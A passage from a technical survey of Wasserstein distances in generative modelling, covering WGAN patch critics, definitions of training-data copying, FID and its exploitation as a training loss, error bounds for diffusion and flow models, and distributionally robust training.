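To find these minima, Elnekave and Weiss alternate between computing the optimal plan for the current images and moving each generated image to the point with the lowest average distance from the training images that the plan assigns to it. Neither step can increase W1. They applied this procedure, called OT-Means, to 70,000 face photographs from the FFHQ collection at 128 by 128 pixels, with M = 10,000. Each generated image had to average at least seven faces, and the results were blurred. They also trained FastGAN, an efficient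 image generator, in a version with the same M. Its faces were sharp and realistic, but its exact W1 was about 18,200, compared with about 7,690 for the blurred images.

They also trained FastGAN with M = 70,000, so that copying every photograph would have given a W1 of zero. FastGAN produced new faces instead, and its W1 was far from zero. This confirms, without any sampling error in the distance, the pattern in the c-transform experiment that the generator with the better images has the worse W1.

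### Convolutional critics compare patches

One possible explanation is that alternating small updates to the two networks never gets near the minimum. Elnekave and Weiss tested this on three sets of 1,000 images: white squares, handwritten digits and small faces. They used fully connected critics, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel. A wide enough critic of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

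With M = 64, the WGAN's images were blurred like those of OT-Means, and its exact W1 was nearly as low. The W1 of 64 randomly selected real images was clearly higher. With M = 1,000, the WGAN copied the training images, although the generator received only the critic's gradients and trained on batches of 64. Ordinary WGAN training can therefore come close to minimising W1 between images, and it then produces the averages and copies expected from the theorem.

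Most GANs for images have convolutional critics, which apply the same small filters at every position. Each unit in the later layers then depends on only one patch of the image. Suppose the critic averages over all positions before it computes its score. The score then has the form

f(image) = the average of h(patch) over all patches in the image,

for some function h. The average score of a set of images is the average of h over all their patches, so two sets with the same distribution of patches get the same average score from every such critic, however the patches are arranged. Elnekave and Weiss conclude that training with this critic minimises W1 between the distributions of patches. Constant factors may differ, because limiting the slope of f and limiting the slope of h are not quite the same.

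Other convolutional critics have a separate weight for each position in their last layer. Such a critic could set the weights to zero at all positions but one, so its largest possible gap is at least as large as the patch distance at any single position. To minimise this gap, the generator must put the right kinds of patches in the right places, such as eyes in the upper half of a face.

To check the theory, they kept the generator and M = 64 from the small experiments and replaced only the critic with one that used 15-by-15-pixel patches of the 64-by-64 images. The new images had sharp details but little overall structure, and resembled those from a generator trained directly on a sliced Wasserstein distance between patches. With larger patches, the images reproduced more of the overall structure.

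### Patch distances of realistic generators

For the full collection of 70,000 faces, Elnekave and Weiss measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between real and generated patches at each position, then averaged over positions. DCGAN is an older convolutional generator.

| Images compared with the real faces | Number of possible images | Patch distance |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 10,000 | 0.044 |
| DCGAN | 70,000 | 0.040 |
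| DCGAN | unlimited | 0.058 |
| FastGAN | 10,000 | 0.056 |
| FastGAN | 70,000 | 0.045 |
| FastGAN | unlimited | 0.033 |
| OT-Means | 10,000 | 0.099 |
| Photographs of animal faces | – | 0.145 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | – | 0.181 |

Ranking by patch distance reverses the ranking by whole images. With 10,000 possible images, OT-Means has less than half of FastGAN's W1 between images but nearly twice its patch distance. When M equals N, copying real patches minimises the patch distance. FastGAN's patches were close to real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between a generated patch and its nearest real patch, though patches of similar colour score highly on this measure anyway.

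Elnekave and Weiss therefore answer the claim that WGANs work because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance. They argue that a successful WGAN does minimise a Wasserstein distance, but the critic's architecture makes it a distance between patches instead of whole images. Averaging patches does less harm than averaging faces, since small patches vary less, and a generator can combine copied patches into a face that is not in the training data. This account also fits Stanczuk and colleagues' observation that accurate estimates of the batch distance gave similar results with convolutional and fully connected networks. Those estimates used the c-transform, which computes one of the two dual functions from the pixel distance between whole images, so using a convolutional network for the other function does not turn the loss into a comparison of patches.

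Under both explanations, a good GAN does not minimise the pixel-based W1 between whole images. The evidence for the patch explanation is strongest in the small experiments. For the large ones, the table shows that patch distances are low, but not that they are as low as possible. A practical critic's receptive field can also cover most of the image, so the theory applies only if the critic mainly uses small patches, as earlier work suggests it does. GANs with the original −log D loss behaved similarly in the small experiments, although the proof does not cover them. The critic's architecture may therefore matter more than the choice between these losses.

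A patch distance of zero guarantees less than a W1 of zero between images. Suppose half of the people in the training data have two blue eyes, half have two brown eyes, and no patch is large enough to contain both eyes. A generator that chooses the colour of each eye independently produces the right patches at every position, but half of its faces have one eye of each colour. The guarantee does not cover how distant parts of an output fit together.

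### Copying the training data

A generator that copies its training data has a W1 of zero from the empirical distribution. It also does well on W1 from the true target, which is the distance most theorems use. Singh and Póczos proved that if the target has no special structure, the empirical distribution typically approaches it as fast as any method can. A generator proven to achieve the best possible rate in this setting may therefore still only repeat its training data.

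Better rates are possible for smooth targets, and a generator that achieves them cannot be copying all its outputs from the training data. In the 20-dimensional cube, every distribution on 10,000 points is at least 0.55 from the uniform distribution. By the triangle inequality, a generator within 0.1 of the uniform distribution must be at least 0.45 from every distribution on its 10,000 training points. But it could still copy some of them. Suppose a generator matches the target perfectly, except that one output in a thousand is a copy of one person's photograph. Its W1 distance from the target is at most 0.001·D, where D is the largest distance between two images, so the copy can appear regularly even when W1 is that small.

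A useful definition of copying must therefore look at individual training points. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, call a generated example a copy of a training point x if it lies in some ball B centred on x that meets two conditions:

- The model's probability of B is at least λ times the true probability of B, where λ is a chosen number above 1.
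- The true probability of B is at most γ, a chosen limit that keeps the ball small.

The comparison with the true distribution is necessary because even a perfect model sometimes produces an output close to a training point. The copy rate is the share of outputs that copy a training point. If the true distribution is continuous with a finite density, the copy rate is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that picks training examples at random.

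An earlier test reported copying if the training points were, on average, much closer to the generated points than to new test points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this test can miss copying. In their example, a model produces an exact training point 40% of the time and a point from a badly fitted distribution otherwise. The bad points are so far from the training data that they cancel out the copies in the average. Their definition gives the correct copy rate of 40%. Estimating the rate from data is harder, because the balls are often too small to contain enough samples. Their algorithm extrapolates from larger balls, which works only if the probability of a ball changes smoothly with its radius.

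### Requiring an invertible generator

A constraint on the generator can exclude copying in advance. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues, 2024) studies generators g whose noise u is uniform on a d-dimensional cube. It requires g to have an L-Lipschitz left inverse, a function h with h(g(u)) = u for every u, so that h recovers the noise from the image.

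Each image then comes from at most one noise vector, and any single noise vector has probability zero, so the generator produces an exact copy with probability zero. Near copies are limited too, because if g(u) is within ρ of a training image x, then u = h(g(u)) is within Lρ of h(x). So the noise vectors that produce near copies of n training images all lie in n balls of radius Lρ. For d = 20, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5/L, these balls fill less than 0.03% of the cube, so less than 0.03% of outputs are within ρ of any training image.

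Vardanyan and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a bound on W1. For every distribution Q on the n training images,

W1(generator, Q) ≥ 1 / (2L · (1 + (2·V_d·n)^(1/d))),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. With the same d and n, the bound is about 0.21/L. It shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the training set grows. They also prove that the constrained generator approaches the target at this same rate, for d above 2, if a smooth map with a smooth left inverse can produce the target. No generator with this rate can be much further from its training data, because the training data themselves are within order n^(−1/d) of the target.

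The guarantee weakens as L grows. If the generator maps distant noise vectors to nearly identical images, h must map those images to points far apart, which makes L large and the bound small. The guarantee therefore requires outputs that vary with the noise, so it fails for a generator that has collapsed onto a few images.

In practice, Vardanyan and colleagues train a third network as h and add a penalty to the generator's loss, equal to a weight times the average squared distance between h(g(u)) and u. This makes the generator only approximately invertible, and their bound for this case is weaker. They tried weights of 0, 1, 4 and 8 on points along a spiral, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The penalty did not reduce the quality of the outputs. It did not make them more original either, because the generators trained without it were not copying. The experiments therefore do not test whether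 the penalty stops a generator that would otherwise copy.

Both definitions of novelty depend on the ground cost. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images would not count as copying, because its outputs are far from the originals in pixel distance, even though a person would recognise the copies immediately.

### Learned features as ground cost

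A common remedy is to measure distance between features instead of pixels. A network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the ground cost between images x and y becomes the distance between φ(x) and φ(y). For texts, word embeddings serve as the features. If the features depend much more on a photograph's content than on its lighting, the cost better matches the differences people notice.

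When the ground cost is computed on features, the Lipschitz bound covers only scores that vary smoothly with those features, so it doesn't cover a score that depends on something they ignore. Two different images can also have the same features, which makes the ground cost between them zero. A Wasserstein distance of zero therefore doesn't imply that the distributions of images are equal.

The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image generators. It takes 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and computes their mean and covariance matrix for real and for generated images. It then computes the squared W2 between two normal distributions with these means and covariances:

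FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Real features do not follow a normal distribution, and for other distributions the FID is only a lower bound on the squared W2. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in real images and follows a standard normal distribution in generated ones. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the FID is 0, but W2 is about 0.64. The margin bound for harmful outputs requires an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the features, which a low FID does not provide. A forbidden output that appears once in a million images hardly changes the mean or the covariance.

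### Where FID and human judgement disagree

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a paper on combining diffusion models, summarises the evidence against treating FID as a measure of visual quality. It cites a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues in which FID correlated poorly with human judgement in some cases and rated diffusion models too low on photographs of faces. It also cites work showing that FID depends on how well the generated images match ImageNet classes, which can make it misleading for faces. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient networks, appears to describe the Stein study and reports no strong relationship between scores such as FID and people's ability to tell fake images from real ones.

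These comparisons involve generators that developers chose partly for their FID. The disagreement can grow when training minimises the score directly. FID was long impractical as a loss because estimating its 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix takes far more images than fit in a batch. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by keeping running averages of the features' mean and second moments over many batches, while computing gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. Training with statistics from the current batch alone worsened the FID from 3.31 to 3.84, whereas training with running averages improved it to 0.81.

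They then trained the same generator on the same kind of distance, using features from other networks. To compare these distances, they divided each one by the distance for real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. A ratio of 1 means the generated images score as well as real photographs by that measure. DINOv2, SigLIP2, CLIP and MAE are newer networks that learn image features in different ways.

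| Images | FID | Ratio, DINOv2 | Ratio, SigLIP2 | Ratio, CLIP | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception (FID) | 0.81 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

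The generator trained on Inception features has a better FID than real validation photographs. FID compares images with the training set, and a generator can fit that set's mean and covariance directly. The validation photographs are a separate sample, so their mean and covariance differ somewhat. An exact copy of the training set would have an FID of zero.

The other networks still separate this generator's images from real ones easily. Yang and colleagues also judged that the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best images. Generators trained on newer features produced objects with better structure, even when their FID was worse than the original's. In another case, training on FID made the average ratio worse. The generator JiT-L, which normally takes 50 steps per image, had an FID of 2.59 and an average ratio of 10.73. A one-step version trained on FID had an FID of 0.77,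 but its average ratio rose to 12.86.

Training on several kinds of features at once gave the lowest average ratio in the table. Part of this gain is expected because three of the six networks in the average also supplied features for the training loss. CLIP was not one of those three, but its ratio still fell from 23.30 to 9.81, so some of the improvement extends to features outside the training loss. In a separate test, people preferred images from generators trained on the three kinds of features to images from the original generators. They still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator, even though FID had ranked that generator above real photographs.

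Researchers now also use FID to score single images. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) defines a reward for an image as the rate at which the FID would fall if the generator produced that image slightly more often. With a single feature of value z, the reward is

−2(μ_g − μ_r)(z − μ_g) − (1 − σ_r/σ_g)·((z − μ_g)² − σ_g²).

If the means already agree but the generated images vary too little (σ_g < σ_r), the reward grows with the distance of z from the mean. An unusual image then gets a high reward whether it is a good photograph or a defective one, because the reward depends only on how the image affects the mean and the variance.

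*AdvFD* (2026) calls the exploitation of such gaps "Fréchet hacking" and attributes it to the fixed feature networks, which miss some of the remaining differences between real and generated images. It keeps these networks and adds one that continues to train alongside the generator, so that it can detect differences the fixed ones miss. The paper reports better results both on the features used in training and on others. The added network does much the same job as the critic in a WGAN. As with the critic, the ground cost now changes during training, so a developer can't compare losses from different times as if they measured the same distance.

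## Diffusion and flow models: the distance as a proved bound

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models learn by regression. A network makes a prediction from a noisy example, and training reduces the average squared error of these predictions. Training does not compute a Wasserstein distance, but theorems turn the error into an upper bound on the W2 distance between the model's outputs and the target. The margin argument for harmful outputs needs such an upper bound, but these bounds multiply the error by a factor that can be extremely large.

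### Training by regression

A flow-matching model moves a point from random noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. A network supplies the velocity v(x, t), which is the direction and speed of a point at x at time t. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a noise vector x₀, a training image x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ on the straight line between them.
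3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between v(x_t, t) and x₁ − x₀, the velocity along that line.

Many of these lines cross, and at each crossing the network can give only one velocity. It minimizes the squared error by giving the average velocity of the lines through that point. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2023) starts from the known result that if points drawn from the noise distribution follow this average velocity, they end up distributed exactly as the data.

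A diffusion model mixes each training image with more and more noise until only noise remains. Its network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. The score at a noisy image is proportional to minus the average noise that could have produced it, so the network can learn the score by predicting the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the score, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step. Without the fresh noise, the method is a special case of flow matching.

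A developer cannot tell from the training loss alone how accurate the network is. Suppose the noise and the data are both standard normal numbers. Because the lines between noise and data cross, even the perfect velocity has an average squared error of π/2, or about 1.5708. A velocity that differs from the perfect one by 0.01 has a loss of about 1.5709. For real images, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so a developer cannot subtract it from the training loss to find the error used in the theorems.

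### From velocity error to W2

Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the learned velocity v and the perfect velocity v*, averaged over times and over the points on the true paths. Start two points at the same noise vector. Z follows v* and ends at a sample from the target, while Y follows v and ends at an output of the model. If v is L-Lipschitz in x, the gap between them satisfies

growth rate of |Y_t − Z_t| ≤ L·|Y_t − Z_t| + |v(Z_t, t) − v*(Z_t, t)|.

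The first term is the effect of the existing gap, and the second is the new error at time t. An error at time t can grow by a factor of at most e^(L(1−t)) by time 1, and this factor never exceeds e^L. The root-mean-square gap at the end is therefore at most e^L·ε. Pairing the two endpoints that share a noise vector gives a coupling of the model's outputs with the target, so

W2(model, target) ≤ e^L·ε.

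With L = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 148 × 0.01, or about 1.5.

This agrees with Benton and colleagues' theorem, in which L may vary over time and its integral replaces L in the exponent. The theorem assumes that the sampler follows the learned velocity exactly, with no error from finite steps. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the learned velocity and the error on the true paths, which is where training also measures the error. If it used the true velocity's constant instead, the error would have to be small on the model's own paths, where training does not control it. Some limit on the learned velocity's steepness is necessary, because without one it could steer outputs into a tiny region that the true paths almost never visit and be badly wrong there while barely raising the training loss.

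The factor e^L is somewhat loose. Keeping e^(L(1−t)) inside the average over time replaces it with √((e^(2L) − 1)/(2L)), which lowers the bound in the example from 1.5 to 0.47. No smaller factor holds for every flow. If the true velocity is L·x and the learned one adds the same error at every point, with size proportional to e^(L(1−t)), the outputs shift by exactly the amount of the bound. In the example, that flow also widens the noise distribution by a factor of 148, so a shift of 0.47 hardly matters. The exponential factor matters more when a flow pulls neighbouring points apart without widening the whole distribution much, as it does at the boundary between two clusters.

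### When the bound is informative

The bound has to be small compared with the distances between outputs. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image lies between −1 and 1, two images are at most 111 apart, so a W2 bound above 111 carries no information. An error of 0.01 in each number gives ε = 0.01·√3072, or about 0.55.

| L | e^L | Bound for ε = 0.01 | Bound for an error of 0.01 in each of 3,072 numbers |
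|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5 | 82 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 220 | 12,200 |

Even a W2 of 1.5 limits harmful outputs to 1% only if they are at least 15 away from everything the target produces.

Real data tend to make L large. Near time 1, small differences between noisy images determine the details of the result, so the velocity becomes steep. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the steepness grows without limit. A flow with finite total steepness cannot reproduce such data exactly from normal noise, because it gives every region of the output space a positive probability, including regions where the target has zero probability.

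Benton and colleagues therefore aim for a slightly noisy version of the target. If the remaining noise has size γ, the exponent grows only like log(1/γ), so the exponential factor becomes a power of 1/γ. With the best choice of γ, the bound on W2 shrinks like ε^(1/(2λ+1)), where λ measures how irregular the data are. For log-concave distributions, such as normal distributions, whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, λ is 1. For a mixture of normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres within R of the origin, they show that λ = 1 + R²/σ² is enough. If R = 3σ, this gives λ = 10, so ε must be 10²¹ times smaller to make the bound ten times smaller. They expect real models to do much better than this worst case, because errors need not point in the directions that the flow stretches most, but they do not establish how much better.

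### Bounds for diffusion models

*Score-based Generative Modeling Secretly Minimizes the Wasserstein Distance* (Kwon, Fan and Lee, 2022) gives an early bound on the Wasserstein distance for diffusion models. The bound is the square root of the score-matching loss times an exponential factor, plus an offset because the sampler starts from pure noise instead of fully noised data. The exponent uses a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the score pulls points apart and is negative where it draws them together. Computing this constant is NP-hard. Kwon and colleagues estimated it by grid search for three two-dimensional datasets, where the bound held but was well above the measured distance. Spectral normalisation and weight clipping narrowed the gap, but strong constraints raised the training loss and made the samples worse.

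Later work has mostly reduced the number of steps the sampler needs. *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance* (Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan, 2025) traces how the number of steps for a W2 error of ε in d dimensions fell from d⁵/ε¹² to d⁴/ε², then to d/ε², and with its own result to √d/ε. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give about 3 × 10²⁹, 9 × 10¹⁵, 307,000 and 554 steps. The last rate is optimal for the standard sampler, which needs that many steps even when the target is a normal distribution.

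Arsenyan and colleagues also added random noise to every evaluation of the score in models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, and the images looked as good as before. Their bound explains this, because independent errors with mean zero partly cancel over many steps, while systematic errors do not.

Two papers from 2026 extend the rate to other data. Koike (2026), in *Wasserstein bounds for denoising diffusion probabilistic models via the Föllmer process*, covers more ways of spacing the steps, including the widely used cosine schedule. Zhang, Pang and Wang (2026), in *Enhanced convergence guarantees of score-based generative models in W_2-distance beyond log-concavity*, prove a bound of the form

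W2 ≤ C·(√(Td)·h + e^(−T)·W2(target, noise) + T·ε₀),

where h is the step size, T is the total time and ε₀ is the score error. The three terms come from the finite steps, the start from pure noise and the imperfect score. They also analyse a midpoint sampler, which evaluates the network about twice per step but needs fewer steps.

| | Assumption about the data | Where the score error must be small | Steps for a W2 error of ε |
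|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenyan and colleagues | Bounded data plus smooth noise, or bounded data whose log-density has limited upward curvature | At every possible input | √d/ε |
| Koike | The log-density has limited curvature at every noise level | On the sampler's own outputs | √d/ε |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard sampler | Weakly log-concave, with a one-sided limit on steepness | On the sampler's own outputs | √d/ε |
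| Zhang and colleagues, midpoint sampler | As above, and the score changes smoothly over time | On the sampler's own outputs | √d/ε^(2/3) |

Weakly log-concave distributions can have several peaks, as long as they behave like a log-concave distribution over long distances. Mixtures of normal distributions with equal variances are an example. Zhang and colleagues note that if the variances differ, the assumptions may fail or the constants may grow with the dimension.

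Training does not minimise the quantity in the third column of the table. Koike points out that training measures the score error on noised data, but most W2 bounds hold only if the error is small at the points the sampler visits, which depend on the learned score. A bound can use the error on noised data instead, but then the learned score must also be smooth. According to *Wasserstein Convergence of Critically Damped Langevin Diffusions* (2025), essentially all such convergence proofs assume that the network has learned the score to within a uniform error. None derives this from the training procedure.

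The exponential factor also remains. For two equally likely clusters, each a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −a and a, Koike's theorem applies with L = a² and multiplies a constant score error by up to 4·e^(a²). The multiplier is 11 for centres 2 standard deviations apart, about 32,000 for 6 and about 290 billion for 10. Zhang and colleagues state that their constant C depends exponentially on the shape of the data, and leave a polynomial dependence to future work. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) measures the score error on noised data, as training does, but has a factor of exp(R²/(2τ)), where R is the extent of the data and τ is the variance of the noise already in them. If R is ten times √τ, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

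Part of this sensitivity is real. If the centres are 10 apart and the model puts 51% of its outputs in one cluster instead of 50%, W2 is about 0.5. The sampler assigns each output to a cluster at high noise levels, where the clusters overlap, so a small error there can change the share of outputs in each cluster.

The step-size condition is strict too. Zhang and colleagues require the step size h to be below 1/(2L + 1)², where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the score and the score of pure noise. For L = 10, the sampler needs about 2,800 equal steps to cover the total time of 6.3 suggested by d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1. JiT-L, the image generator from the previous section, uses 50 steps. With 50 equal steps over the same total time, the theorem would apply only if L were below about 0.9.

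### A good score that copies the training data

Even a small score error does not guarantee new outputs. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, consider a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible training loss on n images y₁, …, y_n. The minimiser has an exact formula:

s(x, t) = the sum over i of w_i · (e^(−t)·y_i − x)/σ_t²,

where σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t) is the variance of the noise at time t. The weights w_i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−|x − e^(−t)·y_i|²/(2σ_t²)), so the nearest training images count most. This is the exact score of the noised training set, and reversing the noise with it leads back to the training set. If the sampler stops slightly early, at noise time δ, each output is a training image, shrunk very slightly, plus noise of standard deviation σ_δ. For δ = 0.01 this is 0.14. Li and colleagues ran the sampler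 with this score on CIFAR-10 and got blurred copies of the training images.

They also prove that the same score is close to the true one if n is large enough. The usual theorems then guarantee that the distribution of outputs is close to the target, even though every output is a blurred copy of a training image. For a 20-dimensional normal target, the n they prove sufficient grows like (2δ)^(−12), which is about 2 × 10²⁰ at δ = 0.01. For bounded data, it is exponential in d/δ. With fewer images, a developer could usually detect the copying by measuring the loss on new images, because a new image with little noise is far from every training image and the minimiser's score there points towards a training image instead of the new one.

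Li and colleagues measure closeness in total variation, which weakens the example. If the total variation is at most 0.01, the share of outputs within any given distance of the training set differs by at most one percentage point from the share for new images with the same noise. The outputs are then hardly closer to the training set than new images would be. A small W1 or W2 does not guarantee this.

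### Preventing copies

Trained networks often avoid copying because they do not reach this minimum. Vu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-Centric Perspective*, summarise two explanations from earlier work. One is that the network fits the training score well in some regions and poorly in others. The other is that it learns the general distribution before it memorises examples, and that more training data delays memorisation. They also list remedies, including smaller networks and changing the sampler's path when it seems to be heading for a copy.

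Their own remedy is to train more often on very noisy images. They tested it on pictures of Pokémon and flowers and reported less memorisation. However, they measured memorisation by averaging each generated image's distance to all the training images. An exact copy has about the same average distance as any other typical image, so this measure cannot detect copying.

Other methods change the score formula. *Wasserstein proximal operators describe score-based generative models and resolve memorization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the round blur around each training example with one whose shape the model learns. The model can then spread outputs along the surface on which the data lie instead of away from it. The paper demonstrates this on small illustrative problems.

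Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, use the copying score but change how sampling ends. The sampler stops early and then takes one large final step. Substituting the formula for s shows that this step lands exactly on the average of the training examples weighted by w_i. A sample stopped between several nearby examples therefore becomes a mixture of them, whereas the ordinary sampler would have moved it to one of them.

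For data on a smooth d-dimensional surface without edges, Lyu and colleagues prove that the W1 error shrinks like n^(−2/(d+4)), ignoring logarithms, compared with n^(−1/d) for copying the training data. In 20 dimensions, reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10¹² times as much data rather than 10²⁰. The theorem doesn't require any network to find a minimum, which makes it stronger than most results about trained models. But the sampler needs the whole training set for every output, and an average of photographs looks sharp only if they are nearly identical. Image collections are rarely dense enough for that, so the method could produce the same blurred averages as minimising W1 between pixels.

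### Pairing noise with data

In flow matching, the developer can also choose how to pair noise vectors with images. Benton and colleagues draw the two independently, which makes the paths curve. If noise and data are both standard normal numbers, a point that starts at x moves inwards to 0.71x at time ½ and then returns to x. Its velocity at time 0 is −x, so a one-step sampler ends at 0 wherever it starts. With any data, every output of a one-step sampler is the average of the data.

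Optimal-transport pairing draws the pairs from the coupling that attains W2. In the example, it pairs each x with itself, so the velocity is zero and a single step gives the right answer. In general, two lines of this coupling never meet at the same time between their endpoints, because swapping their destinations would lower the total squared distance. The network therefore has no differing velocities to average, so the perfect paths are straight and one step along them is enough.

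Nobody knows the best coupling for real data, so developers approximate it within batches. They draw m noise vectors and m images, find the matching with the lowest total squared distance, and train on those pairs. In the example, a sample that starts at x = 1 and takes one step with the perfect velocity lands at 0 when m = 1 and at 0.39 when m = 2. It lands closer to the correct value of 1 as m grows. In high dimensions, even large batches contain few close pairs, so the paths become only somewhat straighter and the sampler still needs several steps.

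Pairing does not change how often each noise vector or image appears over many batches, so the perfect velocity still leads from noise to data for any m. The bound e^L·ε keeps the same form, although L and ε can change. In the example with normally distributed numbers, exact pairing lowers the exponential factor from 2 to 1. However, if the data are −1 and 1 with equal probability, exact pairing sends all negative noise to −1 and all positive noise to 1. The velocity then has a jump at x = 0 from the start, which a smooth network cannot reproduce. With independent pairing, the velocity starts smooth and steepens only later.

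Exact pairing removes two difficulties described earlier. The lowest possible loss is zero, so the loss on new pairs equals ε². A one-step sampler also avoids the exponential factor, because no later steps amplify its error, and its W2 error is at most the velocity error at time 0. Pairing within batches doesn't guarantee either result.

If the model responds to prompts, matching noise to data can remove a guarantee that independent pairing provides. Suppose the prompt "left" should produce −1 and the prompt "right" should produce 1. Matching that ignores the prompts pairs "left" with mostly negative noise during training. When a user later enters "left", the sampler draws positive noise half the time, a combination the network has rarely or never seen. Matching separately for each prompt avoids this, but it requires several training examples with the same prompt in a batch.

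## Training for the worst case within a Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust training uses a Wasserstein distance as a radius and minimises the worst average loss over the ball around the data:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all distributions P within ρ of the data, of (the average of ℓ(θ, z) under P).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, z is an example (an input with its correct label) and ℓ is the loss. The ball includes distributions whose examples never occur in the data, so robust training can protect against slightly altered inputs. It limits only the average loss, and only for shifts that are small under the chosen ground cost.

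### A price for moving examples

No computer can search through all the distributions in the ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual that replaces this search with a separate problem for each example. Let c(z′, z) be the cost of moving example z to z′, usually the squared distance, and let ρ limit the average cost. The ball then contains every distribution within a W2 distance of √ρ. For a price γ per unit of cost, the perturbed loss of an example is

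φ_γ(z) = the maximum, over all z′, of ℓ(z′) − γ·c(z′, z).

If the loss and the cost are continuous, the largest average loss in the ball equals

the minimum, over γ ≥ 0, of γρ + (the average of φ_γ over the data).

Any distribution in the ball can be coupled with the data at an average cost of at most ρ. For each pair, ℓ(z′) is at most φ_γ(z) + γ·c(z′, z). Averaging over the pairs shows that every γ gives an upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case. Blanchet and Murthy's formula for the worst-case probability of a harmful output is the same dual, with a loss of 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest.

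Suppose the loss on a number z is z² and the data are 1 and 3, so the average loss is 5. For γ above 1, the most damaging move takes z to γz/(γ − 1), and the perturbed loss is γz²/(γ − 1). With ρ = 0.2, the bounds are:

| γ | 1 moves to | 3 moves to | Average squared move | Average perturbed loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
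| 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 0.0125 | 5.25 | 9.45 |

The lowest bound is at γ = 6, where the moves use exactly the permitted budget. The moved points have an average loss of (1.44 + 12.96)/2 = 7.2, so the bound is exact. Moving both points equally far, by √0.2, would raise the average loss only to 6.99. The worst case moves the point at 3 further than the point at 1 because the loss is steeper at 3.

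Training then changes the model to reduce this worst case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the known formula for a linear model that predicts θx, with squared error and fixed labels. Over a W2 ball of radius δ, the worst-case loss is (root-mean-square error + δ|θ|)². Suppose two examples both have the input 1, with labels 1 and 3. Ordinary regression chooses θ = 2. With δ = 0.6, robust regression chooses θ = 1.25, which lowers the worst-case loss from 4.84 to 4 but raises the loss on the original data from 1 to 1.56. Because θ is smaller, changes to the input change the robust model's predictions less.

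### The training loop and its certificate

Sinha and colleagues choose γ in advance instead of ρ. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Draw an example z from the training data.
2. Starting from z, take several gradient steps that increase ℓ(z′) − γ·c(z′, z). The result is the perturbed example z′.
3. Change the parameters θ by a small step that lowers the loss on z′.

Examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, so only the input can change. Sinha and colleagues used 15 gradient steps in part 2, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

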